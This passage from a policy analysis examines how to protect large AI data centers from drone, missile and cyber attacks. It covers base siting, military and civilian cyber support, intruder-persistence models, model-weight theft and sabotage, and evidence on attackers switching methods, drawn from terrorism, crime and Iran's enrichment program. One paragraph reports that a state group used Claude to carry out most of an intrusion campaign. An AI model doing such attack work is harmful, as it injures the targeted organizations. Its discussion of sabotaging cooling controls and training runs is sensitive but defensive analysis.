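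An attacker may still overestimate the defenses. A rival that sees Patriot launchers in satellite photographs of Fort Bliss might assume that some are ready to fire, which would deter it for a while. But its analysts can read deployment announcements and notice that there is no radar beside the data center.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger national missile defense, which the administration soon named Golden Dome. It is meant to protect the country from ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles and other advanced air attacks, including those by Russia and China. The plan combines new sensors and ground-based interceptors with weapons in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. In May 2025, Trump promised to finish it before his term ends in January 2029, for about $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting interceptors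 alone could cost up to $542 billion over 20 years. Congress provided roughly $24 billion in 2025.

The system is still under development, and no part of it appears to protect a data center yet. The January 2025 order did ask the Pentagon for a prioritized list of places to defend if a nuclear power attacks the country's people and economy. A multi-gigawatt AI campus could plausibly go on that list, but the government doesn't seem to have published the list.

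Even if Golden Dome works, it only partly favors building on bases. Interceptors in orbit would protect a data center on private land just as well as one on a base. Short-range batteries each cover a small area and need land, power and crews, so the Pentagon could more easily put them on a base it already owns. But a company that chooses a base today for that protection would be taking a risk, because the batteries might arrive years after its chips and the Pentagon might put them somewhere else.

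### Dispersal, burial and spare equipment

Most of the customers hit by the 2026 attacks recovered because their data was stored elsewhere. Datagroup's backups kept its services running while Russian drones were getting through Kyiv's defenses. After repeated Ukrainian strikes on large warehouses, the Russian retailer Wildberries decided to spread its goods across smaller ones, and Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* suggests that Yandex may do the same with its servers.

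The distance between data centers matters as much as their number. AWS had several separate zones in Bahrain and still lost the region because one attack campaign could reach them all. Restoring files from another country is much easier than replacing lost chips, because companies can't afford to keep spare chips idle.

Dispersal also makes air defense harder. Five 2-gigawatt campuses are less tempting targets than one 10-gigawatt campus, but they need five batteries instead of one. If interceptors are scarce, the choice is roughly between a few large, heavily defended campuses and many smaller, lightly defended ones. The 2026 attacks suggest that smaller campuses are the better choice, because the defenses were overwhelmed or bypassed in every known case, while dispersal limits the damage from a raid of almost any size.

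Burial can protect the chips. Several European companies already run data centers in Cold War bunkers, Meduza notes. After the October attacks, Russia's digital ministry circulated guidance favoring sheltered sites for critical systems, and industry sources expect protection costs to raise prices by about 10 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Circulates Data Center Defense Guidance After Drone Strikes* (2026). But outdoor cooling equipment and transmission lines would remain exposed. A buried campus would still stop if drones destroyed its cooling, but it could restart much sooner than if it had lost its chips, because cooling units are far cheaper and easier to replace.

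Yandex's experience suggests that some cheaper measures that don't require a military base would be worthwhile too. Fire walls can keep a fire in one wing from spreading to the rest of the building. Closed cooling loops, which OpenAI plans to use in Ohio, don't blow outside air over the servers and so should keep out most of the soot. Owners should keep any spare transformers well away from the originals, so that one raid doesn't destroy both.

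The UAE's Stargate project in Abu Dhabi, which Iran has threatened by name, was planned for a ten-square-mile site and is now reportedly under review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A site that big is hard to cover. A gun with a range of two kilometers protects about 13 square kilometers, half the area of the campus, and most of the guns would be too far from the point of attack to help.

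If the UAE shrinks or moves the campus, Iran will have changed the plans for the largest AI site outside the United States without hitting it. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets again if the fighting resumed.

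## Military cyber protection for a private tenant

Burying a data center doesn't protect it from intruders who come in over its fiber-optic cables. The US military has thousands of specialists who fight such intruders, but it divides its cyber work by who owns a network, not by where the network is. A commercial data center at Fort Bliss therefore gets no military network defense just by being there, and any help it can get is also available to companies on private land.

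### What Cyber Command defends

U.S. Cyber Command is the military headquarters for operations in computer networks. Its commander, who also runs the National Security Agency (NSA), described three missions to senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026): defending the military's own networks, supporting commanders in the field, and defending the country against foreign hackers.

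The third mission belongs to a unit whose job is to "deter, disrupt, and defeat" hostile cyber actors, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber National Mission Force*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) lists four missions and describes this one more broadly, as defending critical infrastructure and democratic processes. An attack on a 10-gigawatt AI campus could fit either description. But the unit mainly pursues attackers, often on foreign networks, and leaves American companies to run their own firewalls.

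The Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC), which took that name in May 2025, handles day-to-day defense of the Defense Department's own network. It divides the network into 45 areas belonging to the military branches, regional commands and agencies, and it can order all of them to take steps such as installing an urgent patch or disconnecting an infected machine. A tenant's network is outside all 45 areas, so DCDC can't give the tenant orders and has no duty to watch its servers.

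If the Army connects its servers at Fort Bliss to the department's network, DCDC will defend them. Carlyle would still be responsible for the commercial halls next door, even if both halves shared a cooling plant. In that case, an intruder could shut down the Army's servers by breaking into the cooling controls on the commercial side, without entering a military network.

Cyber Command also has Cyber Protection Teams, which help local staff defend military systems, but it has few to spare. Rudd told the senators that his forces meet readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". A commander short of teams will send them to protect a missile-warning network before a commercial tenant.

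### What the leases and the law provide

The public lease documents don't fill this gap. The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the notice for its first four bases, gives the aim as maximizing the Army's financial return and doesn't mention network defense. The U.S. Air Force's published answers about its leases don't mention it either. An Air Force unit that wanted to use a tenant's computers would negotiate that separately from the lease.

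No federal law appears to extend military network defense to a commercial data center just because it stands on leased land. Neither the military nor any tenant has published an agreement that does so.

The military has broader legal authority to conduct cyber operations abroad. Section 394 of Title 10 lets the Defense Secretary conduct them in response to a foreign power's attack on a "United States person", a term that includes companies. Cyber Command could therefore disable the servers of a group that attacked OpenAI's campus in Ohio. It could do the same for a company in a rented warehouse, but section 394 doesn't entitle either company to help.

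The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 5, comes closest to promising such protection. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" companies that develop advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, mock attacks, help with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security for data centers. They are voluntary, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The memorandum depends on funding from Congress and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The administration doesn't appear to have announced a partnership covering a leased site.

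The White House compares the technical help it has in mind to what defense contractors already get. The NSA offers contractors free services, including a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites and scans of the systems they expose to the internet. A company that only rents land from the Army probably doesn't count as a contractor. OpenAI sells to the Pentagon, so it could qualify wherever its chips are.

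A purchasing contract could therefore do more for a tenant's cyber security than the lease. The same memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on. If the Army buys computing at Fort Bliss, it has good reason to set security requirements for the shared power and cooling controls too.

### Who helps a company with an intruder

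The military and the NSA can warn a company about a threat, advise it, search its network if invited, or act against the attackers abroad. Warnings are the easiest to get. Cyber Command exchanges information with more than a hundred companies through a voluntary program called Under Advisement, and Rudd credits the program with helping network owners fix weaknesses and remove intruders. The command can also provide advice through research agreements, under which its experts work with a company's staff on detecting intrusions.

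Most of the military's searches for network intruders take place in other countries. In a "hunt forward" mission, a team visits an allied country with its permission and searches its networks. Cyber Command ran more than two dozen of these missions in 2025. The teams often publish the malware they find, which lets companies everywhere block it. Inside the United States, a military team would normally come only if a civilian agency asked the Pentagon for help and the owner agreed.

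A company with an intruder in its network would usually deal with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, offers free scans and advice and helps victims recover. The FBI investigates and can get warrants and seize the attackers' servers. Both agencies can help whether or not the victim is on a base. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so its help may be slower now.

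AI is not one of the 16 sectors that the government designates as critical infrastructure, although large data centers partly fall under information technology. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposes making AI a sector of its own, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give AI companies access to more federal services and tools, regardless of whose land they use.

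A 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they share data about cyber threats, but a stopgap measure extends this protection only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want to extend it through 2035 in the annual defense bill, which is stalled in Congress. If the protection lapses, a company's lawyers may delay a warning that its engineers want to send within minutes.

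| Who | What a private data center can get | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command | Warnings, advice, operations against attackers abroad | A voluntary arrangement, or a presidential decision to act |
| DCDC | Nothing for the commercial halls | The network must belong to the Defense Department |
| NSA | Threat intelligence and free security services | Usually a Pentagon contract |
| CISA | Scans, advice, help with recovery | The company asks |
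| FBI | Warnings, investigation, seizure of servers | A suspected crime or foreign threat |
| The company's staff | Constant monitoring, patching and repair | The company pays |

The company's own staff do most of the work of defending its network. They see network activity as it happens, decide who gets a password and can disconnect a machine without asking anyone. A leading AI company can also pay security engineers several times a military salary, so its team may well be better than the one defending the neighboring base's networks.

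### Access prepared years in advance

The base's fence and guards protect a data center only against someone who has to be there in person, such as a visitor who plugs a device into a server. They make a data center in the middle of Edwards no safer from a hacker in another country than one on private land.

Hackers can also break into a network years before they attack it. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies described a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon, which had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations and in some cases kept its access for at least five years. The group showed little interest in ordinary espionage, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt services during a crisis or war. It mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on its victims' computers,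 so antivirus programs had little to detect.

One Volt Typhoon victim was the small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The hackers had been inside its network for more than 300 days when the FBI called in November 2023. US officials have not publicly reported finding Volt Typhoon in an AI data center, but Rudd described continued Chinese efforts in 2026 to "burrow into" American infrastructure and prepare for an attack.

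For a cyberattack, p, the chance of success, therefore depends mostly on whether the rival has working access when it wants to strike. Suppose that a rival outside the network has a chance a of getting in each month, and that once it is in, the defenders have a chance b of finding and removing it each month. Over a long period, the share of months in which the rival has access is

p = a ÷ (a + b)

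If a is 5 percent and intruders stay for ten months on average, about as long as the stay at Littleton, then b is 10 percent and p is 33 percent. If they stay for five years on average, b is under 2 percent and p is 75 percent.

In the earlier example, a rival that fears retaliation needs a p of at least 35 percent to attack. Defenders who catch an intruder within ten months would just about deter that rival. A rival that expects to hide its role needs only 5 percent, and defenders would have to catch 95 percent of intruders within a month to get p that low. These figures are illustrative and assume that access always leads to a successful attack, but they suggest that searching for intruders matters as much as keeping them out.

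The formula also assumes that the rival knows its chances of success, but in networks neither side can judge them well. A company that finds no intruders may have missed them. The rival can't be sure that its access still works, or that the defenders haven't found it and left it open to watch the intruders. That uncertainty may discourage an attack, but the defenders can do little in public to increase the rival's doubt, because they have to keep their monitoring as secret as a jammer's frequencies.

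A blocked hacker also loses little beyond some time and perhaps a tool, and can try again the next day. A government that already has access to a system has done most of the work of an attack. If it attacks, it would mainly lose the access itself, since an attack usually reveals it. China might want to save any access it has for a war over Taiwan rather than use it to cause a delay in peacetime.

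### Persistent engagement and its critics

The political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett have argued since 2017 that deterrence is the wrong strategy for networks. In their view, interconnected networks put rival states in constant contact, and new software weaknesses keep appearing, so no defense stays strong for long. Most hostile operations also do too little harm to justify a war, so threats of retaliation don't stop them. They propose a strategy called persistent engagement, in which a state continually looks for weaknesses before its rivals exploit them, hunts for intruders and disrupts their tools.

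Cyber Command adopted the idea in 2018, along with a strategy of "defending forward", or stopping attacks close to their source. The hunts abroad are part of that strategy, according to DVIDS (2026), the military's media service. In the formula above, disrupting a rival's tools lowers a, and publishing its malware raises b. Rudd argues that information sharing makes hostile campaigns "more expensive for them and less consequential for us", an argument close to the logic of denial.

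Fischerkeller and Harknett, by contrast, don't expect the rival to give up. If they are right, military operations could make cyberattacks on a data center less successful without making them less frequent. The deterrence argument for base siting, however, depends on the rival deciding not to attack.

Joseph Nye, another political scientist, thought this was too pessimistic about deterrence. He argued in 2017 that good security discourages less determined attackers, and that economic ties, shared norms and the fear of retaliation outside the network restrain serious ones. No state has caused a major blackout in the United States through a cyberattack, which is consistent with his view but also with the possibility that China is saving its access for a war.

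Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University, worried instead that a rival may see an American operation on its networks as aggression, whatever the Americans intend, and respond with more attacks. He wanted the government to decide in advance how it would tell whether the policy was easing or escalating the conflict. Max Smeets, another scholar, warned that operating on allies' networks without their consent could damage alliances and disrupt the allies' intelligence operations. Fischerkeller and Harknett reply that states generally respect unspoken limits below the level of armed attack. The record so far mostly supports them, since cyber operations have rarely led to military force.

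Volt Typhoon casts some doubt on persistent engagement. One intrusion was at least five years old in February 2024, so it began no later than early 2019, soon after Cyber Command adopted the strategy, and survived years of it. Nobody outside the government can say how many other intrusions the strategy prevented. Any protection it gives covers a private campus as much as a leased site.

### Stealing a model and stopping a training run

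A spy who wants to steal a model has to copy its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. The spy would prefer the data center to keep working so that there is a better model to steal later. A saboteur wants the data center to stop working, and a defense that works against one may do nothing against the other.

Limiting how much data can leave the building slows the theft of a model's weights but does little to prevent sabotage. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the outgoing connection allows only 100 kilobytes a second, copying the model out takes about 230 days. A saboteur only has to get instructions into the building, and those for a cooling pump may fit in a few kilobytes.

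If an intruder stops the cooling pumps, the chips will slow down and then switch themselves off. Permanent damage is harder to cause but possible. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. The Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant that wasn't connected to the internet. The plant's operators saw normal readings during the attack.

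An intruder could also attack the training itself. Deleting the saved copies of a half-trained model would be obvious, and the company could recover if it kept a copy offline. Quietly corrupting the training data or some of the calculations might be worse. If a company saves a copy every hour, it loses about two days of work in a two-day shutdown. If it notices corruption only after 30 days, it loses 30 days of work, and more if it has already deleted the last good copy. For a $50 billion campus written off over five years, each lost day wastes about $27 million, so losing 30 days costs over $800 million.

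That is still much less than a burnt-out campus. A cyberattack that causes only delay is worth less to the rival than a successful missile strike, but it is cheaper and easier to deny responsibility for, so the rival may prefer it. Several inexpensive measures reduce the harm: safety switches that software can't override, valves that staff can turn by hand, offline copies of the model, and spot checks that repeat the same calculation on different chips. A company can take these measures anywhere. They don't remove the risk from tampered parts, outside suppliers or staff recruited by the rival, any of which may already be inside such defenses.

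### What resisting a leading state would take

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five security levels, each of which should probably stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 3 covers criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, which RAND describes as about 100 people working for a year with $10 million. Level 5 covers those states' top-priority operations, with about 1,000 people working for several years with up to $1 billion. A government that thought an American lead in AI would be permanent could easily spend that much, since $1 billion is 2 percent of what a one-gigawatt campus costs.

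Level 5 would require a company to keep the weights on isolated networks, tightly limit the data that can leave, use specially secured hardware and vet its staff much more strictly. Engineers who now test ideas from their laptops would lose much of that freedom. RAND judged in 2024 that companies could not reach this level without help from national security agencies.

Later work has tried to turn the levels into something companies can build. In 2025 the SL5 Task Force began developing designs for level 5, and the White House's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. In 2026 Gekker and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the RAND report, were still asking for standards that specify the controls, access rules and monitoring required at levels 3 to 5, and for ways to verify them. Without an agreed test, a company's claim to have reached level 4 is hard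 to check. The June 2026 memorandum also ordered basic AI security practices for national security agencies, but not for commercial tenants.

The RAND levels measure resistance to theft, so a high level doesn't guarantee that training will continue during an attack. Isolating the network helps against both theft and sabotage, but the cooling plant may be on a different network with weaker protection. A standard for leased sites should cover that plant and require a test of whether the operator can run it by hand.

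Making a campus secure enough to keep out a leading state would also undermine deterrence under theories like MAIM, in which states hold back because rivals might sabotage their AI projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this kind of deterrence requires security good enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other. That is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale.

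A base could make level 5 somewhat easier to reach, because the level also requires guarded buildings and vetted staff. The Top Secret campuses that the Army prefers would have both, but the large commercial sites wouldn't, because they would have their own gates and ordinary hiring.

### AI on both sides

In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions, though it sometimes invented passwords that didn't work.

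Defenders also did well that August, in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The finalists' automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws planted by the organizers in widely used software, and correctly repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software. AI models have become much more capable since then, so both results probably understate what attackers and defenders can do now.

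Gekker and colleagues warn that AI finds software weaknesses faster, leaving defenders less time to respond, and that AI-written code can add weaknesses faster than people can review the code. AI raises both a and b in the formula for p, so whether p rises or falls depends on which grows faster. If the chance of getting in doubles from 5 to 10 percent a month and the chance of removal doubles from 10 to 20 percent, p stays at 33 percent.

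The companies that train the best models have an advantage here, because they can search their own code with a new model before anyone else has it. An executive order of June 2, 2026, is meant to spread that advantage. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. It also tells national security agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity.

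Thirty days may be enough to repair cloud software, which engineers can update in hours, but it is much less useful for the controllers that run pumps and circuit breakers. Owners often wait for planned maintenance to update these controllers, and manufacturers no longer support some older models.

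## Whether blocked attackers switch to other methods

The last premise of the deterrence argument is that a rival facing strong defenses has no other method nearly as good. Air defenses don't stop hackers, so a rival that gives up on drones may try a cyberattack instead. Most research on such switching is about burglars and terrorists. The closest case involving states is the long campaign against Iran's enrichment plants.

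### Displacement and its opposite

Displacement is an attacker's switch to another method, target or time because the first choice has become harder. *Defining Displacement*, a criminology guide for American police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, divides displacement further into changes of time, place, target, tactic and type of offense. A rival that switched methods might hack a data center's cooling controls instead of sending drones. One that switched targets would send the same drones to a less protected campus, and one that changed its timing would wait until the Army moved its missile battery elsewhere.

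Displacement can leave the defender better or worse off. The guide calls displacement "benign" if the new crime does less harm than the one it replaces, as when a robber takes up shoplifting, and "malign" if it does more.

Protecting one target can also deter attacks on others nearby, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. It happens when offenders overestimate how far the protection reaches, or decide that the remaining targets aren't worth the trouble. A data center on private land beside the Portsmouth site in Ohio might benefit if a rival assumed that the Energy Department's guards covered both. But a foreign intelligence service can read permit applications and watch where the guards go, so it is less likely than a burglar to make that mistake.

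### Adding a cyber route to the drone example

In the earlier example, a drone attack on a weakly defended site was worth 45 to the rival. Suppose the rival can also launch a cyberattack with a 0.3 chance of success, a cost of 5 and expected retaliation of 10. Retaliation is lower because the rival can more easily deny responsibility. The target is still worth 100, so the cyberattack is worth 0.3 × 100 − 5 − 10 = 15. The example also assumes that the rival makes one attack and that the defender loses as much from the damage as the rival gains.

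| Defenses | Worth of drones to the rival | Worth of cyberattack to the rival | Rival's choice | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 15 | Drones | 80 |
| Against drones | −15 | 15 | Cyberattack | 30 |
| Against cyberattack | 45 | −5 | Drones | 80 |
| Against both | −15 | −5 | No attack | 0 |

Without defenses, the rival chooses drones and the defender expects to lose 80. If air defenses cut the drones' chance of success to 0.2, the rival switches to the cyberattack. The air defenses have not deterred an attack, but they have reduced the expected loss from 80 to 30. Cutting the cyberattack's chance of success to 0.1 as well makes both attacks unprofitable for the rival.

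In this example, good cyber defense saves nothing while drones can still get through, but it saves 30 once the drones are blocked. Two agencies that each evaluated only their own program could therefore badly misjudge the value of both.

Switching would wipe out the whole gain if the rival's new choice did at least as much expected damage as the old one:

p₂ × V₂ ≥ p₁ × V₁

Here 1 is the blocked route and 2 is its replacement. This happens most simply if the rival sends the drones to an equally valuable campus with no air defenses. The country then still expects to lose 80. If the other campus is worth only 40, the attack is worth 32 − 5 − 30 = −3, and the rival does not attack.

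Mueller argues in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* that protection makes sense in only a few cases, partly because terrorists have an almost unlimited number of targets and can switch from a protected one to another of roughly equal consequence. This is a strong objection to guarding every shopping mall, but a weaker one to guarding the biggest AI campuses, because there may be only a few dozen of them and the government could conceivably protect them all.

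A rival might also have avoided a more destructive method because of its cost and the retaliation it would bring. Suppose a missile strike has a 0.95 chance of success, costs 15 and carries expected retaliation of 60. Its net value to the rival is 20, so the rival prefers drones as long as they work. If air defenses stop drones but not missiles, the rival prefers the missile strike to the cyberattack, and the expected loss rises from 80 to 95.

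Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. If a hacker gets six independent tries, each with a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent. The defender can partly reduce this risk by fixing each weakness after a failed attempt, making the next try harder.

Finally, blocking drones gains nothing if drones were never the rival's first choice. In the example, if the expected retaliation for a drone attack rises from 30 to more than 60, the rival prefers the cyberattack even when the site has no air defenses. This may well be the realistic case for a rival at peace with the United States.

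### Hijackers after 1973

US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and other countries soon did the same. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, the economists Enders and Sandler (1993) used this change to test whether terrorists switched to other types of attack. Their data were quarterly counts of each type of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent counts of all types, and estimates how much each number shifted after a new policy.

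Hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell after the detectors arrived, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. In the two economists' later figures, hijackings fell by just over 12 a quarter, while other hostage-takings rose by about four at first and just over five in the long run. The rise in other hostage-takings therefore offset less than half of the fall in hijackings.

The effect on lives may have been worse. In the updated estimates, attacks with casualties also rose by about nine a quarter at first and 12 in the long run. Few hijackings before 2001 killed anyone, so terrorists seem to have switched to deadlier methods.

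Enders has also described the substitution as one for one, according to Bocchino's University of Alabama article, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. The discrepancy probably depends on which other attacks one counts. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) pooled the research on airport screening and found nearly one-for-one substitution. Hijackings fell by 6.3 per period and other attacks rose by 6.8, and the effect on all attacks together was not statistically significant.

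Lum and her co-authors warn that the pooled numbers are only illustrative, because the studies cover different periods and often reuse similar data. They found just seven works with even moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 on terrorism. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime policies, only one of the five airport studies used data from after 1988, so the results may not apply to airports today.

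Other events at the time make the cause harder to isolate. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, which closed off a favorite destination. International terrorism was also growing in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to airports. Some of the fall in hijackings and some of the rise in other attacks would probably have happened anyway.

Similarly, Enders and Sandler found that fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations, as attackers went after diplomats outside the walls. In *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, Brandt and Sandler (2010) later found that terrorists switched among officials, soldiers, businesses and private citizens as some became harder to attack, although changes in the terrorists' sponsors and preferences also influenced their choices.

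Later research often finds less displacement. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether tighter security in the United States after September 11, 2001, pushed attacks onto American targets abroad. In data from 1994 to 2013, attacks fell both at home and abroad. They explain that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are busy with local conflicts and few can operate far from home. But the United States was also hunting al-Qaeda's leaders during those years, so tighter security can't explain the whole decline.

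The attacks that did take place abroad became deadlier. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020), in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, found that the share of these attacks that killed someone rose from 23 to about 64 percent. Much of that increase came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and without those two countries the rise was 18 percentage points.

Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016) compared attacks between 1999 and 2011 with the dates on which Israel finished each section of its West Bank barrier. They concluded that the barrier and the security operations around it reduced suicide bombings and other attacks, with little sign that attackers had moved elsewhere. But in Gaza, which Israel had fenced earlier, armed groups fired thousands of rockets over the fence and dug tunnels under it. Those groups had money, workshops and years to prepare, so they were closer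 to a state than a lone bomber is.

### Burglars, robbers and the Bogotá experiment

There is much more evidence on ordinary crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the evaluations contained 572 checks for side effects, which found displacement in 26 percent of cases and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. In 13 studies with enough data to compare, the displaced crime was on average smaller than the reduction achieved.

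This is encouraging for anyone building a fence, but the checks don't match the data center problem very well. Almost half tested whether crime moved to another place. Only 49 tested for a change of tactics, and 11 of those found one. Another 31 tested for a change of time, and 11 found one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* describes the percentages as a general guide because many of the evaluations had weak designs.

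Some displacement also goes unnoticed. When new locks lead a burglar to switch to internet fraud, he disappears from the local crime figures and seems to have given up crime. Similarly, if air defenses led a rival to break into a data center's cooling controls and wait, the defender would see no attacks for several years and might conclude that deterrence was working.

The biggest challenge to the optimistic view is an experiment in Bogotá, Colombia. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to get double the usual police patrols, better city services, both or neither for eight months. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) found that the extra patrols and services had modest effects on the streets that received them, and that in most cases crime seemed to move to neighboring streets. In the working-paper version, they could rule out a total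 reduction in crime of more than 2 to 3 percent.

Property crime moved most easily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. The researchers suggest that crimes with a lasting motive are more likely to relocate than crimes of passion. A thief deterred by police on one street still needs money, but a man deterred from fighting outside a bar usually won't cross town to find another fight.

### How far a state resembles a criminal

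On this evidence, a state should be more likely to switch methods than most criminals. The policing guide attributes displacement to motivation, familiarity with the alternatives, and opportunity. A government that fears a permanent American lead in AI would be strongly motivated for years, and a major power already employs hackers, spies and missile crews, whereas a burglar would have to learn a new trade to commit fraud. In interviews that Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright published in 1984, only 43 percent of burglars said they would look for another target when something stopped them.

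A major power can also use several methods at once rather than switch when one fails. China could prepare a cyberattack and build missiles with different people and budgets, so it was not necessarily switching from another method when its hackers entered American utilities.

States, however, have more to lose than terrorist groups, which often have no territory to bomb or trade to sanction. A blocked state may therefore do nothing, or find a peaceful way to reach its goal. Criminologists note that closing off a crime can make honest work more appealing. Similarly, a rival in AI might spend more on its own data centers, or seek an agreement that limits everyone's.

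This evidence doesn't give a percentage for how often states switch methods when blocked. Barnett and Scher say more research is needed on which methods countries would use to sabotage each other's AI projects and how well those methods would work. Governments have seldom tried to stop a rival's technology program by force, and the cases differ in ways that an average would hide.

### Iran's enrichment program

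Iran built its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret until an opposition group revealed it in August 2002. The plant uses centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. Most of them stood in underground halls beneath concrete and earth, with anti-aircraft guns and missiles nearby. Iran put a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, where outside experts estimate that 80 to 90 meters of rock cover it. Western leaders revealed the plant in September 2009.

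For years, Iran's enemies attacked its nuclear program without bombing its plants. The Stuxnet malware had done its damage at Natanz by early 2010. Assassins killed four scientists in Tehran between January 2010 and January 2012, and in November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier work on nuclear weapons. An explosion in July 2020 wrecked a building at Natanz where workers assembled centrifuges. Another in April 2021 cut power to the underground halls and reportedly damaged thousands of centrifuges. Israel was probably behind most of these attacks, with American help on Stuxnet.

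The choice of targets looks like displacement. The assembly building stood above ground, the halls depended on outside electricity, and the scientists drove to work through city traffic. Israel bombed its enemies' exposed reactors, in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. The Syrian raid came at about the time Stuxnet was being developed, so Israel had not given up on bombing in general. It lacked the heavy bombers and very large bombs needed to reach Fordow, and the hardening was probably a major reason for Israel to use other means.

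Concrete was less of an obstacle for the United States, whose bombers could probably have wrecked the halls at Natanz with repeated strikes. But the United States had well over 100,000 troops in neighboring Iraq, within easy reach of Iranian missiles and militias allied with Iran. In 2008 President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request for bunker-busting bombs. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials wanted the cyber operation to succeed partly so that Israel would not start an air war. In the formula, p was low for Israel and r was high for the United States.

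Iran's secrecy was a third reason. Bombs can destroy only the plants that the attacker knows about, and the discovery of Fordow suggested there might be others. Killing a scientist or supplying a faulty part could slow work at a site that nobody had found. The CIA had passed Iran a flawed design for a bomb component in 2000, several years before the centrifuges at Natanz started up. Covert sabotage therefore began before there was a working underground plant to protect, so hardening can't have been its original cause. Hardening more likely influenced how long the campaign lasted and which parts of the program it hit.

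These second-choice methods did less damage than a successful bombing raid would have. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000, roughly twice as many as in late 2009. Days after the 2021 blackout, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The outcome resembles the second row of the table, where the rival still attacks but the defender loses less.

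Israel and the United States eventually bombed the plants in June 2025. Israel began an overt air campaign on June 13 that also killed at least nine nuclear scientists, and nine days later American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz. The plants were still as deep underground, but other conditions had changed. In 2024, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border, which reduced the likely retaliation. The chance of success had grown because Israel had destroyed some of Iran's best air defenses that October and the United States had spent years developing a bomb for targets like Fordow.

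Burial and air defense therefore helped delay the first open attack on Natanz's underground halls until about 18 years after enrichment began there. In displacement terms, much of the effect was a shift in time. A similar delay could be very valuable to an AI developer, because chips become obsolete within a few years and a training run lasts only months.

The location of a large American data center is public, so a rival has no reason to prefer sabotage because of secrecy about the site. But American retaliation for an open strike would be far worse than anything Iran could threaten, and that alone could make a rival prefer covert attacks from the start. Installing an Army gun to shoot down drones won't change the plans of a rival that was already unwilling to send them.

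### What the belligerents chose in 2026

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all hit data centers that had little or no air defense of their own, but it is hard to find a case where one of them clearly switched to data centers because other attacks had failed. Iran struck Amazon's buildings in the opening days of the war, too early to have learned much from failed attacks on American bases, though it could have expected those failures after its attack on Al Udeid the year before. Iran also kept attacking bases heavily, so it seems to have added data centers to its targets rather than switched to them. Enders and Sandler similarly found that terrorists sometimes increased or decreased their use of different methods at the same time.

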